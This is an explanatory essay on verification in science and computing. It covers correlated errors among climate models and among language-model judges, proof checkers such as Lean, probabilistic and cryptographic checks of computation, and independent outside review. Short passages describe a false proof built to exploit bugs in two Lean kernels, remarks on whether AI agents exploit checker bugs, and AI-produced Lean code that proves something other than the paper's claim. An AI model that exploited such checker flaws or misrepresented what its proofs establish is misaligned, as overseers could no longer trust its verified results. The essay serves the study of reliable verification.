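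Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, used published descriptions to trace the ancestry of 167 models and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often behave alike. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the effective number of climate models*, measured how similar the errors of 24 models were in simulations of the present climate. They estimated that the 24 models were equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent ones.

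Models with no code in common can still share errors. Their developers read the same papers, test against the same observations and have to leave out the same small-scale processes. For example, many climate models produce far too much rain in a second band south of the equator in the Pacific, an error that Tian and Dong (2020) found in three successive generations of models.

How much it counts when all the models agree about the future depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose that five models each answer some yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and that yes and no seem equally likely beforehand. If the models err independently, a unanimous yes makes yes 99.9% likely. If they are five copies of one model, it makes yes only 80% likely, the same as a yes from a single model. Real climate models lie somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows exactly where.

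In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) examined several arguments that a prediction is true because models agree on it, and called the results disappointing. One argument is that if every model makes the same prediction, and at least one model is right about it, then the prediction is true. This is valid, but someone has to show that at least one of the models is probably right, and Parker doesn't think anyone can yet do this for interesting predictions about future climate. Parker also doesn't think agreement should raise scientists' confidence much unless the models would probably have disagreed if the prediction were false. That is hard to establish because the models share ancestry and omissions.

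Elisabeth Lloyd (2015) defends agreement among models as evidence in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*. She considers a group of models that share one causal factor, such as the warming effect of greenhouse gases, but otherwise differ. Each model reproduces the warming of the twentieth century, and separate evidence, such as measurements of how gases absorb radiation, supports many of their different assumptions. Lloyd argues that their agreement shows the result doesn't depend on any one group's formula for clouds. The agreement therefore supports the shared factor in a way that merely counting models would not.

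Lloyd's argument seems right about the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which has plenty of evidence apart from the models. It gives less support to a precise estimate of how much warming will follow. That estimate depends heavily on clouds, and all the models could be wrong about clouds in the same direction. Parker's doubts apply mainly to estimates like this, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Robustness analysis can justify a result, as Durán and Formanek say, but how strongly depends on what the models have in common and on the evidence for those common elements.

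Modellers can at least avoid counting the same model twice. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, give model i a weight proportional to

e^(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + sum over the other models j of e^(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's results and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the results of models i and j. The two σs set how quickly the weight changes with distance. A poor fit to the observations makes the weight's numerator small, and near-duplicates of the model make its denominator large.

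For example, three models might fit the observations equally well. Two are identical and predict 4 degrees of warming, and the third is very different and predicts 2.5 degrees. The plain average is 3.5 degrees. The denominator is 2 for each duplicate and 1 for the third model, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50%, and the weighted average is 3.25 degrees.

The formula can penalise accurate models, because two models might give similar results when both are close to the truth. Kuma and colleagues propose weighting models by family instead, which doesn't depend on the models' results. Neither method can correct an error that all the families share.

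### Language models with the same wrong answers

Companies often have one language model check or grade another's work, on the assumption that the two will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with answers from two public rankings of models. One covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. In the other ranking, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

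Random choice is a low standard because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who took the test separately would also pick those more often. So the models may agree because the same questions are hard for all of them, as happened with Knight and Leveson's students. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement on errors among models from the same company or with the same basic design, and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

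Later studies found that models tend to make similar errors on other tasks too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

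One can express such correlations as a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 judges. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

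The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never be wrong together. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, but some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a model marked wrong may only have chosen another reasonable interpretation. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

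### When one language model checks another

Comparing two models fails to catch an error when both give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) splits the frequency of such cases into two rates. The first is how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and the second is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the rates were 50% and 60%, the comparison would miss the error on 30% of the questions that at least one model got wrong.

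Such agreement also distorts grades. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its answers are marked by a stronger model that gets 80 right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and on nine of those they give the same wrong answer, which the marker counts as correct. The marker also rejects five correct answers because it got those questions wrong itself. The weaker model's score is therefore 70 + 9 − 5 = 74. Kim and colleagues found that markers inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the scores of stronger ones.

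Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple kind of check, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

probability that both accept it = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's result, with a covariance between two particular models in place of the variance of q. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and r is 0.3, both accept the same 3.7% of false claims, compared with 1% under independence. Replacing one model with a less similar one, so that r falls to 0.2, would lower this to 2.8%. If the replacement were instead more accurate, accepting 5% of false claims, the figure would fall to 2.5% even with r at 0.3.

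This may be why choosing a checker from another company helps so little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly by training simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and with another type of classifier the share was no lower. The researchers also used the models' own yes-or-no answers, corrected for a tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so these rates may not apply to models that reason first.

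They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake. Like a metamorphic test, this misses consistent errors, so two models that accept only the claim that 61 is greater will pass.

Asking one model the same question many times is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined sets of 50 answers to difficult science questions from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

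Adding more models doesn't remove the errors that all of them make. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote could have found the right answer to those 17, because no model gave it. With so few problems, the exact rate is uncertain. The 17 are also worth checking by hand, because a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result.

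A company that relies on two models agreeing can measure how often they agree on a wrong answer. If people check 400 randomly chosen answers on which the models agreed, and find that about a tenth are wrong, the company will know the true share to within about three percentage points. But the checkers need a method that doesn't depend on a third model with the same weaknesses.

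## Having a computer check the computation

Two programs can agree because they share a mistake, so it is safer to have a computer check the reasoning or the arithmetic itself. If someone writes out the reasoning as a formal proof, a small program can check every line. Once a large computation has produced a result, a test with random numbers can often confirm it with a fraction of the original work.

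### How a proof checker works

A very simple proof checker might have one rule: from A and "if A then B", conclude B. Someone who starts from A, "if A then B" and "if B then C" can prove C in two lines. The first concludes B, the second concludes C, and each cites the earlier lines it uses. The checker looks up those lines and checks that their form matches the rule, regardless of what the statements are about. Real checkers have more rules, and their proofs can run to millions of lines, but a computer can check them all.

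Programmers call the part that applies the rules the kernel. The much larger software around it helps people, and now AI systems, find proofs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) explains how Robin Milner separated the two about half a century ago by designing a programming language in which only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem". A bug elsewhere may make a proof fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, begins the history of such systems with Automath in 1967 and dates the first version of Coq, now called Rocq, to 1989. Lean, the system that most mathematicians use today, dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean also stores the complete proof, so a separately written kernel can check it again.

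### Maps and oranges

Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which Tymoczko called unsurveyable, depended on a program that nobody had proved correct. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in Coq. It followed a later, simpler version of the argument that used 633 arrangements of countries instead of more than 1,000.

Gonthier wrote the program that tests the arrangements inside Coq. He then proved that if the program returns yes for an arrangement, the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain that arrangement. After that, Coq only had to run the program, and nobody had to turn the many individual colourings into lines of proof.

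Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write a formal proof that a computer could check. Checking one group of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours.

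Another part of the Kepler proof needed upper limits for thousands of quantities. A small example is finding the largest possible value of x + y if 2x + y ≤ 8 and x + 2y ≤ 7. With hundreds of variables, finding the best limit takes a long search, but the proof that it holds can be short. In the example, adding the two inequalities gives 3x + 3y ≤ 15, so x + y can't exceed 5. Hales's team used ordinary software to find which inequalities to add and in what proportions, and the proof checker did only the adding. A mistake in the search software could therefore have made a proof fail, but it could not have led the checker to accept a false limit.

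### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

These projects took years because people had to write the formal proofs. AI systems now write most such proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced a complete Lean proof of the classification, with 43.1 million lines, in 24 days.

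In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found errors in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 needed more serious attention. The largest was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They avoided it by taking a different route, so the theorem still holds. The errors had remained even though about a hundred mathematicians had written the proof over several decades and many more had relied on it.

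On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. A proof checker reliably catches a wrong sign if the step containing it is in the code.

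### Why people still have to read the statement

Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Since the statement is false, nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse, because the checker will then accept a proof of the wrong statement. For example, if someone had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be trivially true because no such n exists.

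Sometimes the code doesn't address the main result. Xena estimates that this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that have Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, so a reader who assumed it did would be mistaken.

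A statement can also be long. To understand what Axiom proved, a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked these carefully, and considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof can reveal some errors in the definitions. If the code defined the largest exceptional group wrongly, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But the proof would not reveal a definition that is too loose, because letting in groups that don't belong only makes the theorem weaker, and the proof still goes through.

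The formal proof may also differ from the one on paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave an AI system a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is incorrect because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked for a Lean version of the proof, the system returned a correct proof that used the factors (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the code passed might conclude that the original proof was sound.

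Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. One lemma in the paper controls the output with four additional derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. The difference matters to someone who wants to use the paper's lemma elsewhere, because the Lean code doesn't establish that version. The paper's version still needs the same peer review as any other proof.

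### Errors in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel failed to check part of certain definitions if the rest of the definition didn't use that part. This let through a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

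A second kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the false proof. Nanoda checked the part that Lean missed, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. This looks like another case of separate programs failing together, as in the experiments with N-version programming. It is a little different because the input was not random. Someone, or some AI system, had constructed a proof that would pass both kernels, which requires only one bug in each.

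Machine Logic questioned in response whether second checkers are worth the trouble, and reported no known case in which one had caught a false proof that the first had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. That seems a good reason to keep the second checker and update it regularly.

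Bugs can also occur outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with Lean's blue check marks beside them. The fault was in a function that extracts parts of a text. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore treats the check marks as enough for everyday work by honest people, but recommends a stricter procedure with external checkers for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions to do so.

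Breitner's answer was to prove a checker correct. Under his supervision, the AI system Claude wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. The proof about con-leche assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, so readers still have to trust both. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the most likely remaining errors are in the compiler and the supporting software. The team therefore translated the kernel into another programming language with a different compiler. A faulty processor could also cause the kernel to accept a bad line, but running the check again on other machines makes that very unlikely.

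### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can be about a program as well as numbers. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the proofs took seL4's engineers about ten times as long as designing and writing the code, and ran to more than 20 lines for each line of code. That much work kept such proofs rare. In March 2026, de Moura (2026) reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression program, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

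A program is correct only relative to a specification. For a compression program, an obvious specification is that unpacking a packed file gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it, so someone has to add that the packed file follows the agreed format, or that it is usually smaller than the original.

*Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) calls for climate modellers to use such methods. The ensemble test can't judge a change that is meant to alter the climate, such as a new formula for ocean mixing. Altuntas and colleagues used the tool CIVL to verify a bug fix in one ocean-mixing scheme. CIVL runs a program with symbols in place of numbers, so one run covers every value the symbols can take.

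A simplified mixing scheme shows what this can achieve. Two layers of water have thicknesses h₁ and h₂ and temperatures T₁ and T₂, and an amount of heat F moves from the upper layer to the lower. In suitable units, the upper layer should cool by F/h₁ and the lower should warm by F/h₂. Suppose a programmer writes F/h₁ in both lines. The total heat afterwards is

h₁(T₁ − F/h₁) + h₂(T₂ + F/h₁) = h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + F × (h₂/h₁ − 1)

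The last term is zero only if the layers are equally thick, so a tester who used only equal layers would never see the error, however many temperatures they tried. The symbolic check reveals the error at once and shows that it occurs whenever the layers differ in thickness.

This algebra assumes exact numbers. In a real run, even the correct program may gain or lose a tiny amount of heat through rounding. Anyone writing a proof about numerical code therefore has to state whether it ignores rounding error or puts a limit on it, which is harder. Altuntas and colleagues mention work that has set such limits for basic matrix operations. Other researchers leave the numbers out and verify only a program's structure, for example to check whether a storm-surge model still behaves the same after an extension.

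Nobody has come close to verifying a whole climate model. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, the 2.5 million lines of CESM would need over 50 million lines of proof, which is not much more than Axiom's agents wrote in 24 days. Specifying what the code should do is a bigger obstacle than the length of the proof. Altuntas and colleagues point out that often no theory determines the correct output of the formulas for clouds, mixing and other small-scale processes, and that these formulas contain many branches. Kludges in the code may have no specification at all.

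### Freivalds's test

A correct program can still produce a wrong result, for instance because of a faulty processor. Checking a run by repeating it takes as much computation as the run itself. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check matrix multiplication, a very common computation, with much less work than repeating it.

Suppose a machine outputs C as the product of the n × n matrices A and B. The checker picks a column r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result to get A(Br), and compares this with Cr. If C is right, the two are equal.

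For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the checker catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr are (19, 43), so the checker misses it.

A wrong product passes each trial with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has some nonzero entry d. In that row, the difference between the two sides is d times one of the random numbers, plus an amount that depends on the others. Whatever that amount is, changing that random number from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less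 than one in a million.

For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the usual method of multiplying takes 10¹² multiplications and about as many additions. One trial consists of three products of a matrix and a column, each with at most 10⁸ multiplications, so 20 trials take at most 6 × 10⁹, about 170 times fewer than multiplying the matrices again. The checker can also run just one trial if it chooses the numbers in r from a million possible values instead of two, because a wrong product then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

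Unlike most of the evidence discussed so far, the guarantee doesn't depend on which errors are typical or on a choice of reference class. Twenty trials are independent because the checker draws the numbers independently, whereas nobody could say that Knight and Leveson's programmers made their mistakes independently. The guarantee holds even if someone made C wrong on purpose, as long as they couldn't know r in advance.

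But the check requires exact arithmetic. With rounding, A(Br) and Cr add the same quantities in different orders, so they differ slightly even if C is as accurate as the machine can make it, and the checker has to allow some difference. If the entries of A and B are random numbers between −1 and 1 in single precision, the two sides are typically in the thousands and might differ by around 0.01. The check would then miss an error of 0.001 in one entry of C. This is often acceptable for detecting faulty hardware, since small errors seldom do much harm in training, and a defect that turns −8.58 × 10²⁰ into almost zero is easy to see. It is less acceptable if someone may be cheating, because they can hide changes inside the tolerance.

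### Proving a large sum in forty rounds

A language model alternates matrix products with other operations, and the company that runs it may want to keep the weights secret. Interactive proofs extend Freivalds's idea to this case. A prover, who has done the computation, answers questions from a verifier, who has a much smaller computer. Many interactive proof systems use the sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990.

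Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy add up to 9 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the claim is true, but the verifier wants to avoid adding them all. The prover first adds up over y only and sends the result, 5x + 2. The verifier checks that the values of this expression at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9. Then the verifier picks a random value for x, say 4, where the expression equals 22.

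Now the prover has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) is 22, and sends 4 + 14y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 18, which add up to 22. The verifier then picks y = 5, where 4 + 14y is 74, and calculates g(4, 5) directly. The result is 4 + 10 + 60 = 74, which matches, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false expression at the start, such as 6x + 2. At x = 4 this gives 26 instead of 22, so the prover would have to defend another false total in the next round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover can escape detection in a round only if the verifier picks the point where the false line crosses the true one. Unless that happens, the verifier finds the error at the end by calculating g directly.

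Each variable takes one round, so 40 rounds are enough for a sum of 2⁴⁰ terms, or about a trillion. If the verifier picks from 10¹⁸ numbers, it accepts a false claim about such a sum with probability at most 40 in 10¹⁸. The prover still has to add all the terms.

Each number in a matrix product is a sum, so a claim about one layer of a network can become a claim about a large sum. The last step in checking that sum requires one value that depends on the previous layer. The prover proves that value in the same way, and so on back to the input. For operations that aren't sums, the prover shows that every pair of input and output is in a table of permitted pairs. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the specification must define all rounding, and the prover can't hide an error within a rounding tolerance.

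The verifier also needs to know that the prover used the right weights. Before the run, the prover publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. In a zero-knowledge proof, the exchange reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The prover can also calculate the "random" numbers from a hash of the messages so far, instead of waiting for the verifier to send them. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

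### What it costs to prove a run

Producing a proof takes a lot of computation, but the amount is falling quickly. *zkGPT* (2025) takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Producing the proof took 388.3 seconds. The proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

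*Sable* (2026) compares systems by their time per parameter and token. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second with a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths with a 32-billion-parameter model, though on a faster GPU and without hiding the weights. FlashProve, another 2026 system, hides the weights and takes 0.56 trillionths, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token.

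At FlashProve's rate, proving a 500-token page from a network that uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token would take 28 seconds. Producing the page takes about 10¹⁴ operations, which a GPU that does 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in half a second. The proof would therefore take over 50 times as long as the answer. A company could prove a few important answers this way, but hardly all of them.

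Attention, where the model compares every token with the others, is often the slowest part to prove. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a network one layer at a time, identifies it as the bottleneck. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, one step of attention accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time in models with between one and two billion parameters. The system's proofs for a 512-token text take from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters, but is done only once per set of weights.

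*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that takes less computation but doesn't provide near-certainty. The prover commits to every intermediate value of the run, and the verifier asks to see the values along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.44 milliseconds. The protocol should work well for detecting a substituted model, because nearly every path would look wrong. It is weak at detecting an error in only a few places. If 1% of paths pass through the error, the verifier needs to check about 300 random paths for a 95% chance of finding it.

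### A valid proof of the wrong computation

A cryptographic proof can catch errors that a second run would repeat. If a compiler bug makes a server drop the most likely token, a second server with the same bug will agree with the wrong output. But that output doesn't follow from the specified arithmetic, so no valid proof of it should exist. The verifier must still trust the cryptography, the program that checks the proof, and the translation of the network into sums and tables.

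Translations can leave something out. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes an audit of Miden, a system that runs programs and proves that they ran as written. Some of Miden's own code accepted a number from the prover without checking it. A dishonest prover could have used this to forge signatures and steal money from account holders. The auditors also obtained 95 machine-checked proofs that other parts of Miden's library were correct.

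The same limit applies to models of nature. If the specification for the cooling coffee has nine steps instead of ten, a flawless proof will certify the wrong temperature, 23.25 degrees. A complete proof that CESM computes its ocean-mixing formula as written would not have kept the simulated Labrador Sea from freezing, because the formula was at fault. For a language model, a proof of inference shows that a specific set of weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. It doesn't show that the answer is true, and proving what the network will do with other prompts takes a different kind of proof. It also doesn't show where the weights came from. If someone altered them before the company published its commitment, every later proof will still be valid.

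## Verification by outside parties

A proof can show that a program ran as specified, but people still choose the specification, the checks to make, and the results to publish. If the developers make all these choices, users have to trust them as well as the program. For example, if a model fails three of 20 tests and its developers publish only the other 17, readers see a perfect record. An outsider who picks five of the 20 tests at random has a 60% chance of picking at least one that the model failed.

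Outsiders may also have different assumptions and stronger reasons to look for mistakes. Programmers who write a second program while working near the original team probably share its beliefs about the problem. In the dispute over supercooled water, the Berkeley group's rivals had much more reason than the group itself to look for mistakes such as its swapped velocities.

### Three kinds of independence

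The engineers' association IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence in its standard for software verification, IEEE 1012. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or test any important tools they share with the developers. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the check, decides which parts to examine, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget, so they can't stop an awkward investigation by diverting the money.

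The 2005 edition, which IEEE has since revised, grades five common arrangements:

| Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate organisation | Full | Full | Full |
| A separate organisation that reports to the company managing the whole project | Full | Partial | Full |
| A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Partial | Full | Full |
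| Another team in the developers' company | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Colleagues who attend the developers' own reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The second row seems to overrate the checkers' independence. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the checkers in this arrangement get their instructions and money from the same organisation as the developers. IEEE gives full marks for financial independence because the checkers have a separate budget, but a separate budget protects them only if the project's managers can't cut it when the project is running late.

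NASA used this arrangement for the Space Shuttle, along with internal checks by the companies that wrote the software. Two outside contractors checked the software, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. One of them, Intermetrics, concentrated on the code for ascent and descent, and checked other parts only when the Shuttle programme said they were urgent. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center didn't report to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided some of its funding.

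However, the Air Force told the National Research Council that the more independent the checkers were of the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. It still thought the checks worthwhile, partly because developers are more careful when they know a competent team will examine their work.

NASA set up a separate verification centre in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993. Its staff rank a system's functions by risk so they can spend most of their time on those where an error would be worst. According to NASA's software handbook, the centre's staff found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both were in operation, although some of the agency's best engineers had worked on them.

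NASA also has a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, which it first issued in 2008 after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Engineers who present a model's results to decision-makers score its credibility from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation and the model's history of use. For several of these factors, the original version also graded the review supporting the score, from an informal look by colleagues at the lowest level to an external review with its own evaluation at the highest.

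### What an outsider can do

Outsiders can check a model in at least four ways, which find different errors:

| What the outsider does | What this can find | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the code with the original inputs | Missing files, undocumented settings, results that nobody can repeat | Mistakes in the code, inputs or equations, because the rerun repeats them |
| Reads the code and inputs | Wrong formulas, forgotten lines, differences from the published description | Compiler and hardware faults, and wrong numbers that look reasonable |
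| Writes a new program from the published description | Coding mistakes and gaps in the description | Mistakes in the description, and mistakes that both teams make |
| Compares predictions with later observations | Any error that noticeably changes the predictions | Errors that cancel out, and errors about situations that haven't occurred |

Attempts to rerun published work often fail. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes a political science journal's check of 24 papers, in which the code for only four ran easily without error and 58% gave results that differed from the published ones. In computational physics, researchers spent up to 40 hours on each of seven articles and only partly succeeded with each.

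Outside parties can check a model without using its original code by writing the program again. *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models* (2021) describes an attempt to do this with a model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine that had influenced British lockdown policy. The original model divides the population into groups, and the new one simulates individuals. If the two lead to different policy recommendations, either the published description leaves out something important or one of the models may be wrong.

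### The code behind a lockdown

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which predicted that around half a million people in Britain could die of COVID-19 if nobody did anything to slow its spread. The prediction came from a program, now called CovidSim, that simulates individual people at home, school and work. Britain went into lockdown about a week later, partly because of the report.

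Few outsiders had seen the code. EPCC's *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (2020) quotes a tweet from the time in which Ferguson described it as "thousands of lines of undocumented C" written more than 13 years earlier. Programmers from Microsoft and GitHub helped tidy it up, and Imperial released the new version in April, but not the original.

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge lists the criticisms that followed in Communications of the ACM. The code had few comments and was reportedly a single file of 15,000 lines, and some of the model's assumptions appeared only in the code. Critics also complained that nobody had peer-reviewed the report. The report had some scrutiny, though, since *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* says that members of SPI-M, the government's group of pandemic modellers, typically reviewed one another's work quickly.

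The most serious complaint was that the program could give different results from the same random seed, the number that fixes its sequence of random choices. Modellers average over many random runs anyway, so this extra variation may not matter. But it makes bugs harder to find, because a programmer who sees two different results can't easily tell whether a mistake caused the difference.

Reading the code turned up fewer problems than the critics expected. John Carmack, a video game programmer who helped tidy the code, ran several analysis tools on it and thought it did better than a lot of more modern code. He reported that the bugs were mostly in parts the program wasn't using. This is one programmer's impression, and such tools can't check the epidemiology.

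### The rerun

CODECHECK is a project in which volunteers rerun the programs behind scientific papers. Its founders, Nüst and Eglen, explain in *CODECHECK* (2021) that the checker follows the author's instructions and reports any problem to the author instead of fixing it. A check usually takes the checker two to five hours, plus computing time.

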